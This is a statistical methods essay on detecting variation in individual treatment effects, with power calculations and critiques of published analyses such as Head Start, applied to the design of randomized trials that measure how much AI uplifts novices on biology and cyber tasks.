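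Ding and colleagues illustrate the search with a simulated trial of 450 people in two groups, of 75 and 375. The effect is constant within each group but differs between them, and the scores are exponentially distributed. Their statistic is the average of the two groups' shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, weighted by group size. The largest p-value from the search is 0.46, close to the 0.43 from using the true effects, while plugging in the estimated effects gives 0.39. A test of a single constant effect for everyone rejects with a p-value below 0.005. The two-group model therefore fits clearly better than a single average effect, and the data provide no evidence of variation within the groups.

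Pooling the residuals of different groups can mislead if the share of people assigned to AI differs between groups. For example, if trained people's scores vary more and most trained people are in the AI arm, the AI arm's residuals will vary more even if effects are constant within groups. Weighting by group size avoids this. If the researchers did not randomize separately within groups, Ding and colleagues recommend using only redraws that keep the number of treated people in each group the same as in the real trial.

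Models of this kind can fail on real data. In *Can Variation in Subgroups' Average Treatment Effects Explain Treatment Effect Heterogeneity?*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated what people in a Connecticut welfare reform would have earned if the effect were constant within each subgroup. They found that this model captured the variation in effects poorly.

### The Head Start results

Ding and colleagues used baseline data in both ways in their analysis of the Head Start Impact Study, a national trial of the preschool program for low-income families. The outcome was the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, a common measure of young children's cognitive ability. They analyzed the 2,238 treated and 1,348 control children with complete data, and redrew the treatment assignments 2,000 times within Head Start centers, as in the real trial.

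They tested four hypotheses about how the effect varies. The adjusted tests control for measures such as the child's pre-test score, age and race, and the mother's education and marital status.

| Model | Effect may differ by | Adjusted for baseline measures? | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | no | 0.033 |
| 2 | nothing | yes | 0.005 |
| 3 | age (three or four) | yes | 0.005 |
| 4 | age, dual-language learner status, and whether early academic skills were in the bottom quarter | yes | 0.003 |

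Models 1 and 2 test the same hypothesis, so the fall in the p-value from 0.033 to 0.005 suggests that adjustment sharpened the test. Evidence of further variation remained even when the effect could differ by age, language and early skills. The slightly smaller p-value for model 4 means little, because a p-value of 0.005 from 2,000 redraws has a standard error of about 0.0016.

Ding and colleagues conclude that there is substantial variation beyond these subgroups, and that policymakers should not base key decisions on the average results alone. The p-values are better evidence that further variation exists than that it is substantial, since a trial of 3,586 children can detect fairly small departures from a model. Missing data are a more serious concern. The full study had 2,644 treated and 1,796 control children, and the analysis left out 15% of the treated group and 25% of the control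 group. If the families who dropped out of the control group differed from those who dropped out of the treated group, the spread of the remaining children's scores could differ between the groups for that reason alone. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these children out could cause problems but do not explore them.

### How much of the variation do recorded traits explain?

*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, a follow-up by the same three statisticians, splits each person's effect into a part that recorded traits predict and a remainder:

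$$\tau_i = X_i^{\mathsf T}\beta + \varepsilon_i .$$

$X_i$ lists person $i$'s traits, starting with a constant 1, and $\beta$ holds the coefficients that best predict the individual effects. The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is the idiosyncratic part. The prediction and the remainder are uncorrelated, so the variance of the effects is the sum of their variances, $S_\delta + S_\varepsilon$.

A trial can estimate $\beta$ without observing individual effects. Regressing scores on traits separately in each arm gives one set of coefficients with AI and another without, and the difference between them estimates $\beta$. In the earlier example with slopes of 1.2 and 0.8, each extra pre-test point adds 0.4 points to the gain. With a pre-test SD of 10, the explained variance $S_\delta$ is 0.4² × 100 = 16.

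The data give only limits for $S_\varepsilon$, which the paper finds by applying the same-order and opposite-order pairing described earlier to the residuals. These limits in turn bound the explained share:

$$R^2_\tau = \frac{S_\delta}{S_\delta + S_\varepsilon} .$$

If the residuals in the example are normally distributed with a variance of 36 in both arms, almost any answer in the range is possible.

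| How a person's two residuals are related | $S_\varepsilon$ | Explained share |
|---|---|---|
| same order | 0 | 100% |
| half the people keep their rank, the rest pair at random | 36 | 31% |
| unrelated | 72 | 18% |
| opposite order | 144 | 10% |

For Head Start, all the child and family measures from the original study together explain between 3% and 76% of the treatment effect variation if the two residuals are not negatively related, and could explain as little as 1% if they are. Having a mother who had recently immigrated, or being a dual-language learner, could each explain a large share, but the lower limit for every trait was below 1%. The upper limit of 76% is below 100% because the residuals in the two arms have different distributions, though chance differences would also lower it somewhat.

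The paper also tests whether the traits explain any variation, by checking whether every coefficient in $\beta$ except the constant is zero. Three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.39, 0.25 and 0.005 for Head Start. The smallest came from ordinary regression, which corrects for chance differences in the traits between the arms. The paper concludes that this correction matters here. Randomization justifies all three versions in large samples, so an analyst needs to choose one before seeing the results. In small simulated trials, ordinary regression rejected a true hypothesis about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

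A further test subtracts the predicted effects from the treated children's scores and checks whether the remaining variance is smaller than the control group's. It was (p = 0.02), so the unexplained part of the effect tended to be larger for children who would have scored lower without Head Start.

Some of the variation in Head Start's effects arose because some families did not follow their assignment. The paper estimates that 69% of the children attended only if assigned to the program, 13% attended either way and 18% never attended. It assumes that assignment has no effect on the last two groups. If a share $\pi$ of people follow their assignment and gain $\tau_c$ on average, noncompliance alone adds $\pi(1-\pi)\tau_c^2$ to the variance of the effects. In an uplift trial where 70% of the AI arm used the system and gained 10 points on average, and the rest never opened it, the added variance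 would be 21, equivalent to an SD of 4.6 points. For Head Start, noncompliance explained between 1% and 16% of the variation.

### Tests that compare only averages

Other tests check only whether the average effect depends on recorded traits. In *Nonparametric Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008), Crump, Hotz and colleagues fit a flexible regression in each arm, with more terms as the sample grows, and test whether the two regressions differ by more than a constant. In large samples, the method can detect curved relationships without the analyst specifying their shape.

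They applied this test to welfare-to-work programs in four California counties. The average effect on earnings was detectably different from zero in only one county. Yet in three of the four, they rejected both the hypothesis that the average effect was zero for every kind of participant and the hypothesis that it was the same for every kind. A program with a near-zero average effect can therefore raise some people's earnings and lower others'.

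The test misses variation among people with the same recorded traits, as Crump and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that, among both trained and untrained novices, AI raises half the scores by 30 points and lowers the other half by 10. The average gain is 10 points in both groups, so their hypothesis is true. Comparing the arms' variances could detect this variation, which would add 400 to the AI arm's variance if gains were unrelated to unaided scores.

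Imai and Li (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, use a machine learning algorithm to rank people by predicted gain, divide them into groups by rank, and test whether the average effect differs between groups. The test is valid in large samples even if the algorithm ranks people badly, but with a bad ranking the group averages will differ little, so the test is unlikely to detect variation. Imai and Li criticize the hypotheses of Ding and colleagues as restrictive because those hypotheses require effects to be identical within a group rather than equal on average. Their own looser hypothesis concerns only group averages, so their test ignores variation within groups. Small trials also leave few people in each group. Dividing 100 participants into five groups, for example, leaves about 10 people per arm in each.

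The test in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* combines machine learning with the interval method:

1. Assume a constant effect and subtract it from the treated scores.
2. Train one model to predict the resulting scores from the traits alone, and another to predict them from the traits and the treatment arm.
3. Measure how much knowing the arm reduces the prediction error for people whose scores the model did not see in training.
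4. Repeat with redrawn assignments to get a p-value, then take the largest p-value over the plausible effects.

If the effect is constant and the analyst assumes the right value, knowing a person's arm does not improve predictions. If AI helps some kinds of people more than others, a flexible model can use the arm to learn that pattern and predict better.

In simulated trials of 100 people with five recorded traits, this test had the most power when the effects depended on the traits in a nonlinear way. The variance ratio had almost no power at one setting, because the treatment reversed the pattern of scores without changing their variance. (The formula printed for this simulation seems to have a sign error, since as written it makes the treated variance larger.) The comparison favors machine learning because the traits determine all of the variation in effects. If effects vary for reasons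 nobody recorded, knowing someone's trial arm barely improves a prediction of their score, even if it greatly changes how uncertain that prediction should be.

Tests that compare averages also have low power in a trial of 100 people. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* simulated explained effects with an SD of 0.2, compared with an SD of 1 for control scores, and found decent power only in large samples. Comparing spread is therefore still worthwhile even if no recorded trait seems to predict the gains.

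### What an uplift trial should measure first

The most useful baseline measure is probably a pre-test, a short task similar to the main one that everyone does without AI before randomization. It can predict much of the variation in unaided scores, which is the assumption behind the table of power figures, and researchers can also use it to see whether AI helps weak or strong performers more. The trial by Hong and colleagues included an introductory pipetting task that could have served as a baseline measure if participants had done it before randomization rather than after.

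A trait can predict outcomes, and so help remove noise, without explaining who benefits. People who scored higher on the study's measure of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the odds ratios were similar in the two arms (1.95 without LLMs and 1.84 with them).

Measuring domain training at baseline could both sharpen the test and explain the variation, but participants in a trial of novices may differ too little in their training for this to work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Recording specific courses and hours of laboratory work would distinguish such participants better than a broad label like "novice".

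Experience with AI probably does little to predict how well someone works without it, but it could matter a lot for how much they gain from using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify whether their results are meant to apply to new or practiced AI users. A short chatbot exercise before randomization would probably measure skill with AI better than asking people how often they use a chatbot. If everyone then receives the same AI training, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, differences in prior experience may matter less.

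Researchers can also use these measures when they assign people to arms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an uplift study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that surveyed people about their coursework and experience with LLMs. The researchers then tried to give the three groups similar proportions of people at each level of LLM experience. Balancing groups this way is sensible if the assignment follows a rule that a randomization test can repeat, such as randomizing separately within each level of LLM experience. Moving people between groups by hand until they look balanced does not provide such a rule.

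## How much variation can a trial of uplift size detect?

Published uplift trials have had between about 10 and 160 participants. Even in the largest, comparing the spread of scores between arms would probably miss variation in the gains unless the gains varied almost as much as unaided scores do, or rose steeply with unaided skill.

### How many people take part

Hong and colleagues, whose laboratory trial had 153 participants, describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as short, limited to ten people or fewer, or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The participants were ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Everyone had two attempts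 at a three-day task of inserting DNA into bacteria and getting them to produce a protein.

The largest cyber trial among these studies is similar in size to the one by Hong and colleagues. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that the research organization RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI. The study used three attack chains (series of steps that make up a cyberattack) and compared people at different skill levels, so the comparisons within each level involve fewer people.

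*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used a different design for each of its two cohorts. In the first, 47 people with a background in science or engineering each worked either with or without LLMs, usually on a single task. An even split would put 23 or 24 people in each arm, but they did not all do the same task, so the SD of their scores would reflect differences between tasks as well as between people. In the second, ten people without that background did many tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Alternation follows a fixed rule, so a randomization test has no other possible assignments to compare with unless each person's starting condition was chosen at random.

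Trials will probably stay about this size for a while. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle to further trials than money.

### The smallest detectable difference in spread

Suppose that the scores are normally distributed and the analyst compares the arms with the log SD ratio. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of trials, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. With $n$ people in each arm, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so the smallest SD ratio that the trial can detect with 80% power is about

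$$\exp\left(\frac{2.80}{\sqrt{n-1}}\right) .$$

The next table converts this ratio into individual effects in two ways. If the gains are unrelated to unaided scores, their variance adds to the variance of the scores, so an SD ratio of $R$ requires gains with an SD of $\sqrt{R^2 - 1}$ times the unaided SD. If the gains rise in exact proportion to unaided scores, a slope of $R - 1$ is enough. With a slope of 0.38, for example, each additional point scored without AI goes with 0.38 points of additional gain.

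| People per arm | Smallest detectable SD ratio | SD of gains needed if unrelated to unaided scores, in unaided SDs | Slope needed if gains rise with unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.34 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.77 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| 76 | 1.38 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

For the smallest trials, the formula understates how large the ratio must be to be detected. The exact F distribution gives ratios of 4.9 with five people per arm and 2.7 with ten.

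Suppose a trial has 76 people per arm, unaided scores have an SD of 20 points, and AI raises scores by 10 points on average. If the gains are unrelated to unaided scores, the trial has 80% power to detect that the gains vary only when their SD is about 19 points. If the gains are also normally distributed, an SD that large means that about 30% of people would do worse with AI and about 16% would gain more than 29 points. If the SD of the gains were half as large, about 15% of people would still do worse with AI, but the trial would have only a 14% chance of detecting that the gains vary. The same trial has 80% power to detect an average gain of 9 points.

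Detection is even harder if weaker participants tend to gain more. If the correlation between gains and unaided scores is −0.5, the SD of the gains must be at least 1.58 times the unaided SD for the trial to detect a wider spread in treated scores. AI could also narrow the spread. The trial could detect an SD ratio of 0.72 or less, which would require a correlation of −0.69 or stronger. For example, the ratio would be 0.72 if AI raised everyone's score and moved each person 28% of the way toward the average.

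Detecting smaller variation in gains takes many more people. If gains are unrelated to unaided scores, a trial needs 66 people per arm to detect gains with an SD equal to the unaided SD, about 630 per arm if the SD of the gains is half as large, and about 8,500 if it is a quarter as large. When the SD of the gains is small, halving it cuts the change in the log SD ratio to about a quarter, so detecting it takes about 16 times as many people. By this calculation, even the Head Start analysis, with 3,586 children, could detect only SD ratios of 1.07 or more, which correspond to gains with an SD of at least 0.38 unaided SDs.

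Mills and colleagues ran simulations and likewise found that single trials have little power to detect a difference in variance unless they are very large. They consider it reasonable to plan a trial around the average effect, because recruiting enough people to compare variances may be impractical.

Measuring a trait that the gains depend on can reveal smaller variation than comparing spreads can. Suppose that half of the participants have some trait, and that the gains differ only between people with it and people without it. With 76 people per arm, a test of whether the average effect differs between these two groups has 80% power if their gains differ by 0.91 unaided SDs. The SD of the gains is then half of that, or 0.45 unaided SDs, compared with the 0.95 needed for a comparison of spreads. This works only if the researchers recorded the trait. A pre-test that predicts half of the unaided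 variance also helps, because it lowers the SD needed for a comparison of spreads from 0.95 to 0.67.

### The simulated power of the randomization test

These calculations are for a comparison of SDs. When scores are normal, this is the most powerful approach, and the randomization test with the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has much less power. Ding and colleagues simulated trials in which gains rose in proportion to unaided scores, with slopes of 0.2 and 0.5, so the true SD ratios were 1.2 and 1.5. The next table gives the percentage of 5,000 simulated trials in which their interval method rejected a constant effect at the 5% level. For normal scores, it also gives the power of comparing SDs, calculated from the standard error formula. Sample sizes are totals for both arms.

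| Scores | People | Slope 0.2: interval method | Slope 0.2: comparing SDs | Slope 0.5: interval method | Slope 0.5: comparing SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 5.5 | 25 | 23.1 | 81 |
| Normal | 400 | 24.8 | 73 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Normal | 800 | 52.3 | 95 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 7.3 | – | 19.3 | – |
| Log-normal | 400 | 19.8 | – | 70.5 | – |
| Log-normal | 800 | 35.1 | – | 94.1 | – |

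With 100 people and a slope of 0.2, the interval method rejected a constant effect in 5.5% of trials, only slightly better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. With 400 people, it had the same power as a comparison of SDs with 100.

Most of this loss comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is an omnibus statistic, meaning that it responds to many kinds of difference between the distributions, and it is less sensitive to a change in spread than a statistic designed to detect one. With normal scores and a slope of 0.5, the largest true gap between the two aligned distributions is only about 0.10, or five people in an arm of 50. If everyone gained the same amount, the gap at that point on the scale would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The true gap is therefore about 1.9 standard deviations from zero, while the log SD ratio is 2.8 standard errors from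 zero. The cutoff also has to be higher because the statistic is the largest gap anywhere on the scale, and a large gap can arise by chance at many points.

The rest of the loss comes from searching over plausible average effects. In Ramirez-Cuellar's simulations of the same setting, the statistic had 38% power without the search and roughly half that with it. Comparing SDs had 81% power, but its advantage is this large only because these gains stretch the distribution without changing its shape.

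With log-normal scores, a slope of 0.5 produces a true gap of about 0.30, three times as large as with normal scores, because so many scores lie close to the lower limit. However, when scores are this skewed, errors in the estimated average effect can produce gaps of a similar size, and the test has to allow for them.

### A non-rejection from 19 workers

Chung and Olivares applied their martingale test to two small field experiments by the economists Gneezy and List on whether workers work harder when paid more than they expected. In one, people entered a library's holdings into a computer for an advertised wage of $12 an hour. The 10 people in the control group received that wage, while the 9 in the treatment group learned just before starting that they would get $20. In the first 90 minutes, the treatment group entered an average of 51.7 books per person and the control group 40.7.

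The test of whether the raise affected everyone equally gave a p-value of 0.24, or 0.47 after a correction for testing four periods of the day. Chung and Olivares interpret this as evidence for a constant effect, but a trial this small can hardly provide it. With 10 people in one arm and 9 in the other, even a comparison of SDs on normal data has 80% power only if the true SD ratio is at least 2.6. Even if the raise had affected workers very differently, the test would probably not have rejected a constant effect. The martingale test is also extremely conservative with so few people. Its false rejection rate was zero with 13 normal scores.

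The other experiment, on door-to-door fundraising, had 10 people in the control group and 13 in the treatment group. The p-value was 0.88 before lunch and 0.085 after lunch, and correcting for two tests raised the after-lunch value to 0.27. An analyst who looked only at the after-lunch data might have reported weak evidence of varying effects.

### Extreme scores and rare gains

Comparing SDs takes more people if the scores have heavy tails (more extreme values than a normal distribution). With the same kurtosis $\kappa$ in both arms, the required number is $(\kappa - 1)/2$ times the number for normal scores. Exponential scores have a kurtosis of 9, so the trial needs four times as many people. With 76 people per arm, the smallest detectable SD ratio is 1.38 for normal scores, 1.90 for exponential scores and 1.23 for scores spread evenly over a range. For log-normal scores, the formula is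 of little use in a trial of ordinary size.

A single unusual participant can greatly change an arm's SD. In an arm of 50 people with an SD of 10 points, replacing one typical person with someone who scores 60 points above the average raises the SD to about 13. One trained biologist accidentally admitted to a trial of novices could therefore make the effect of AI appear to vary widely between people if assigned to the AI arm, or hide real variation if assigned to the control arm.

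A few exceptional gains are easy to miss. In the earlier example where only five of a hundred novices gain, comparing SDs with 50 people per arm has roughly 80% power if the five are the strongest novices and 50% if they have a typical mix of abilities. If they are the weakest, power is close to the 5% false-positive rate. The AI arm also has an 18% chance of including at most one of the five.

Rarer gains may not appear in the data at all. If one novice in a hundred would gain greatly, there is a 46% chance that an AI arm of 77 people contains no such novice, and then no statistic can detect the effect. When researchers expect a few large gains, Ding and colleagues suggest considering tests designed for that pattern, such as Paul Rosenbaum's randomization tests. These tests gain power by assuming more about how the effects vary.

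### Unequal arms and several tasks per person

Moderately unequal arms reduce power only slightly. For normal scores and 100 people in total, the smallest detectable ratio is 1.49 with arms of 50 and 50, 1.55 with 70 and 30, 1.66 with 80 and 20, and 2.00 with 90 and 10. Dividing people among more arms also reduces power, although METR points out that adding another AI model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. If 153 people were split into three arms of 51, the smallest detectable ratio between any two arms would be 1.49, compared with 1.38 in a two-arm trial.

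Giving each person several tasks can increase power because averaging their scores reduces the variance due to luck. Suppose the unaided scores on one task have a variance of 100, half from stable differences in skill and half from luck that varies between tasks. Suppose also that AI raises each person's score by the same amount on every task, and that these gains have a variance of 50 across people and are unrelated to skill. On a single task, the variance is 100 without AI and 150 with it. Averaging five tasks reduces the luck component to 10, so the variances become 60 and 110. With 50 people per arm, power rises from 29% to 56%. More tasks can raise it only to about 68%, because the differences in skill remain.

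Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a laboratory protocol into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. Each person would then have a score on every segment, and these scores could be averaged. But averaging also reduces task-specific variation, such as when AI helps someone grow cells but misleads them about DNA.

In the example, half of the variance is stable from task to task, so five scores from one person are not equivalent to scores from five people. If an analyst treated every score as if it came from a separate participant, a comparison of SDs would wrongly reject a constant effect about 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Averaging each person's scores first avoids this error, as does a randomization test that moves all of a person's scores together in each redraw.

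Giving each person more tasks cannot fully compensate for having few people. Suppose that the ten people who alternated between conditions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had done so many tasks that the researchers knew each person's average gain exactly. If gains in the wider population were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the population SD of gains would still run from 0.69 to 1.83 times the SD observed among those ten people.

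### Planning the test and reporting the result

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail what participants do at each stage. This is sensible for a trial of ten people. Such records can show where an AI system misled someone, but not what that person would have done without it, so larger trials should still compare the arms formally.

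Researchers who ran three independent tests and reported the smallest p-value, instead of choosing the statistic in advance, would wrongly reject a constant effect 14% of the time. Tests on the same scores are correlated, so the actual rate would be lower, but probably still well above 5%. Researchers can plan two tests and reject a constant effect if either p-value is below 0.025, which covers two patterns of variation with little loss of sensitivity. With 76 people per arm, the smallest detectable SD ratio rises only from 1.38 to 1.43.

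It is better to simulate the power of the planned test than to rely on a formula for normal scores. The analyst can start with unaided scores from a pilot or an earlier trial, then:

1. Draw a simulated group of the planned size from those scores.
2. Add gains that follow a plausible pattern, and keep every score within the limits of the scale.
3. Assign people to arms exactly as the real trial will.
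4. Run the planned test, including any adjustment for a pre-test.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and count the rejections.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The analyst should try several patterns of gains, including gains unrelated to skill, gains concentrated among the weakest, and a few very large gains. A run where everyone gains the same amount checks the false rejection rate. For the interval method, the default settings of hettx require 75,500 reshuffled trials for each simulated one, so using fewer assumed effects and redraws makes sense at this stage.

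The results should include the estimated SD ratio with a confidence interval, whether or not the test rejects. Mills and colleagues also generally prefer estimates to tests, partly because other researchers can combine estimates across trials. An interval makes it harder to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that everyone gained equally. If the two SDs were identical in a trial with arms of 77 and 76 and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.80 to 1.25. Even if gains were unrelated to unaided scores, the SD of the gains could then be as large as three quarters of the unaided SD. Analysts with skewed or heavy-tailed scores should use a kurtosis-corrected standard error, which would usually give a wider interval.

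## Which outcomes make the comparison misleading?

Comparing the spread of results is least useful when the outcome has only two values, success and failure. The main outcomes of the largest laboratory uplift trial, which Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, were of this kind. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) report that the 153 novices worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, with a stated goal for each task but no protocol. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm and five of the 76 in the internet arm succeeded at all three.

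| Outcome | LLM arm | Internet arm | p-value (one-sided) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 | 0.80 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 | 0.87 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 | 0.88 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 | 1.42 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 | 1.51 |

The last column gives no information beyond the two success rates. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and a share $p$ of people succeed, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls toward zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Help therefore increases the variance on a hard task, where most people fail even with it, and reduces the variance on an easy task, where most people succeed without it.

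A constant effect on such an outcome could only be −1, 0 or 1. An effect of 1 would mean that everyone fails without AI, and an effect of −1 would mean that everyone succeeds without it. The internet arm had both successes and failures at growing cells, so the only possible constant effect is zero. The constant-effect hypothesis is then the same as Fisher's hypothesis that the LLMs changed nobody's result, which Hong and colleagues had already tested with Fisher's exact test, giving the p-value of 0.059.

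Software for the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would still produce a number. But with the assumed effect set to 0.136, the difference between the two success rates, it would give people who failed without AI a score of 0.136 with AI, when the only possible scores are 0 and 1. If the LLMs raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, no test is needed to show that the effect varied, because some people went from failure to success and others did not.

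### What interaction tests and progress through the steps can add

Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect on growing cells depended on recorded traits. LLM access multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.8. The largest estimated interaction was with earlier LLM experience. Each additional SD of experience multiplied that factor by 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.16, so the benefit could fall steeply with experience or rise slightly.

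Two of the four traits were measured after baseline. The 127 people who took the nonverbal reasoning test took it at the end of the study, and the YouTube searches happened during it. LLM access could have influenced who stayed to take the test and how much people searched.

Whether an effect varies between groups also depends on the scale. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 50% to 60% in one group and from 10% to 14.3% in another. The odds ratio is 1.5 in both groups, so an interaction test on that scale would find no difference between them, although the gain in percentage points is more than twice as large in the first group. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) points out that an effect can be homogeneous on one scale and heterogeneous on another. The choice of scale matters because an effect that varies less across groups is more likely to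 carry over to new ones.

The trial's records of partial progress contain more information than its success rates. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, from starting the task to meeting its final criterion. For every step except the final one in molecular cloning, a larger share of people reached it in the LLM arm than in the other arm. In a regression for ordered categories, the probability that LLM access helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

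That regression assumes LLM access multiplies the odds of reaching every step by the same factor, so it estimates a typical benefit and does not test for variation. An analyst could relax the assumption and check whether the benefit is larger at early steps than at late ones. This would show where in the task AI helps but would not identify the people it helps.

The steps also have to measure what they are supposed to. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' requests and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. The original coding credited 56 people in the LLM arm with requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested extra DNA fragments along with the correct ones. In their last attempt, 33 people used the right fragments, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 people succeeded.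 If people in one arm tended to request more fragments than those in the other, the step for requesting materials would partly measure ordering habits.

### Scores without a natural unit

Nobody knows whether moving from step 2 to step 3 is as large an achievement as moving from step 6 to step 7. The same is true of most rubric scores. This affects any claim that gains are equal. For example, gains that are constant in points are not constant in logarithms.

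Suppose the two arms' cumulative distributions are continuous and never cross, so that at every score, a smaller share of people fall at or below it with AI than without. By a theorem of the mathematician G. E. H. Reuter, some rescaling that keeps all scores in the same order then makes the two distributions differ only by a constant shift, which gives them equal variances. David Cox cited the theorem in 1984, but Reuter's proof was lost, and Ding and colleagues supply a new one.

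The new scale can be built in steps of one unit. Suppose a score of 20 without AI has the same rank as a score of 30 with AI. The new scale places 20 and 30 one unit apart. If 30 without AI has the same rank as 45 with AI, then 45 goes one unit above 30. The steps continue in the same way up to the highest scores and down to the lowest. The scores between 20 and 30 can go anywhere between those two points as long as they stay in order, and the matching of ranks then determines the position of every other score. The steps cannot stall partway, because they could only stall at a score with the same rank in both arms, and the curves would meet there. In this example AI multiplies scores by 1.5 at every rank, and the logarithm is one scale that works.

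If AI improves the whole distribution, whether gains are found to vary on a rubric depends on how the rubric spaces its points. Suppose a rubric has four levels. From lowest to highest, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people in the internet arm score at each level, compared with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% in the AI arm. Here are three ways to assign points to those levels.

| Points for the four levels | Variance, internet arm | Variance, AI arm | Variance ratio |
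|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 (finishing counts most) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.43 |
| 0, 4, 5, 6 (getting started counts most) | 5.6 | 4.3 | 0.77 |

The same people in the same categories can produce a larger, smaller or nearly equal spread, depending on the scores assigned to the categories. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) states that these scores are often arbitrary and that even an average effect can look substantial under one set and absent under another.

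If the two distributions really cross, for example because AI leaves more people below 20 and also lifts more people above 80, the effect varies however the scale is spaced. No order-preserving rescaling can turn one distribution into a shifted copy of the other. An apparent crossing in a small trial can easily be due to chance, so it needs its own test.

When the distributions do not cross, researchers need a reason for preferring one scale. Ding and colleagues repeat an example from Berrington de González and Cox, in which a cube root might be sensible for a volume in cubic centimeters but not for a sum of money. In an uplift trial, the researchers should choose the points before seeing results, preferably so that equal differences in points represent equal amounts of something meaningful, such as expert time saved. They can then repeat the test with one or two other defensible spacings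 and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Ceilings and floors

A rubric with a maximum score can make equal gains look unequal. Suppose a rubric stops at 10 points, five people have skill worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points without AI, and AI adds 4 points' worth to each.

| Skill without AI | Skill with AI | Recorded score with AI | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
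| 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

The variance falls from 8 to 2.56, a ratio of 0.32. The effects on the recorded scores do vary, so it is correct to reject a constant effect on scores. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI is more useful to weaker people, because everyone's skill rose by the same amount.

A ceiling can also hide real variation in the treatment effect. If AI raised each person's skill by half instead, the variance of skill would rise from 8 to 18. But the recorded scores would be 3, 6, 9, 10 and 10, with a variance of 7.4, so the two arms would have almost the same variance.

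Floors have the opposite effect on the variance. Suppose a task is so hard that the three weakest of five people score 0 without AI and the others score 2 and 4. If equal gains in skill lift the scores to 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the variance more than triples, from 2.56 to 8. AI then seems to help mainly the strong, but the two weakest people gained fewer points only because their skill started below the level needed to register on the test. Floors are probably the bigger danger in uplift trials, given how few people finished the later tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial.

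Ding and colleagues doubt that a constant effect is worth testing when many outcomes are exactly zero. In the Connecticut welfare experiment, roughly half the sample had no earnings. A constant effect would mean the reform changed everyone's earnings by the same dollar amount, including the earnings of people who would otherwise have earned nothing. They call this hypothesis nonsensical, although their test remains valid for it.

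An analyst can check for a ceiling or floor by counting the people in each arm who have the highest or lowest possible score. If there are many, the analyst can compare the arms only at ranks where neither arm has reached the limit. In the table above, the gains at the three lowest ranks are all 4, as expected if skill shifts by a constant. The difference in means underestimates that shift, at 2.8, because of the ceiling. It is better to avoid the problem by piloting the rubric and adding easier and harder items.

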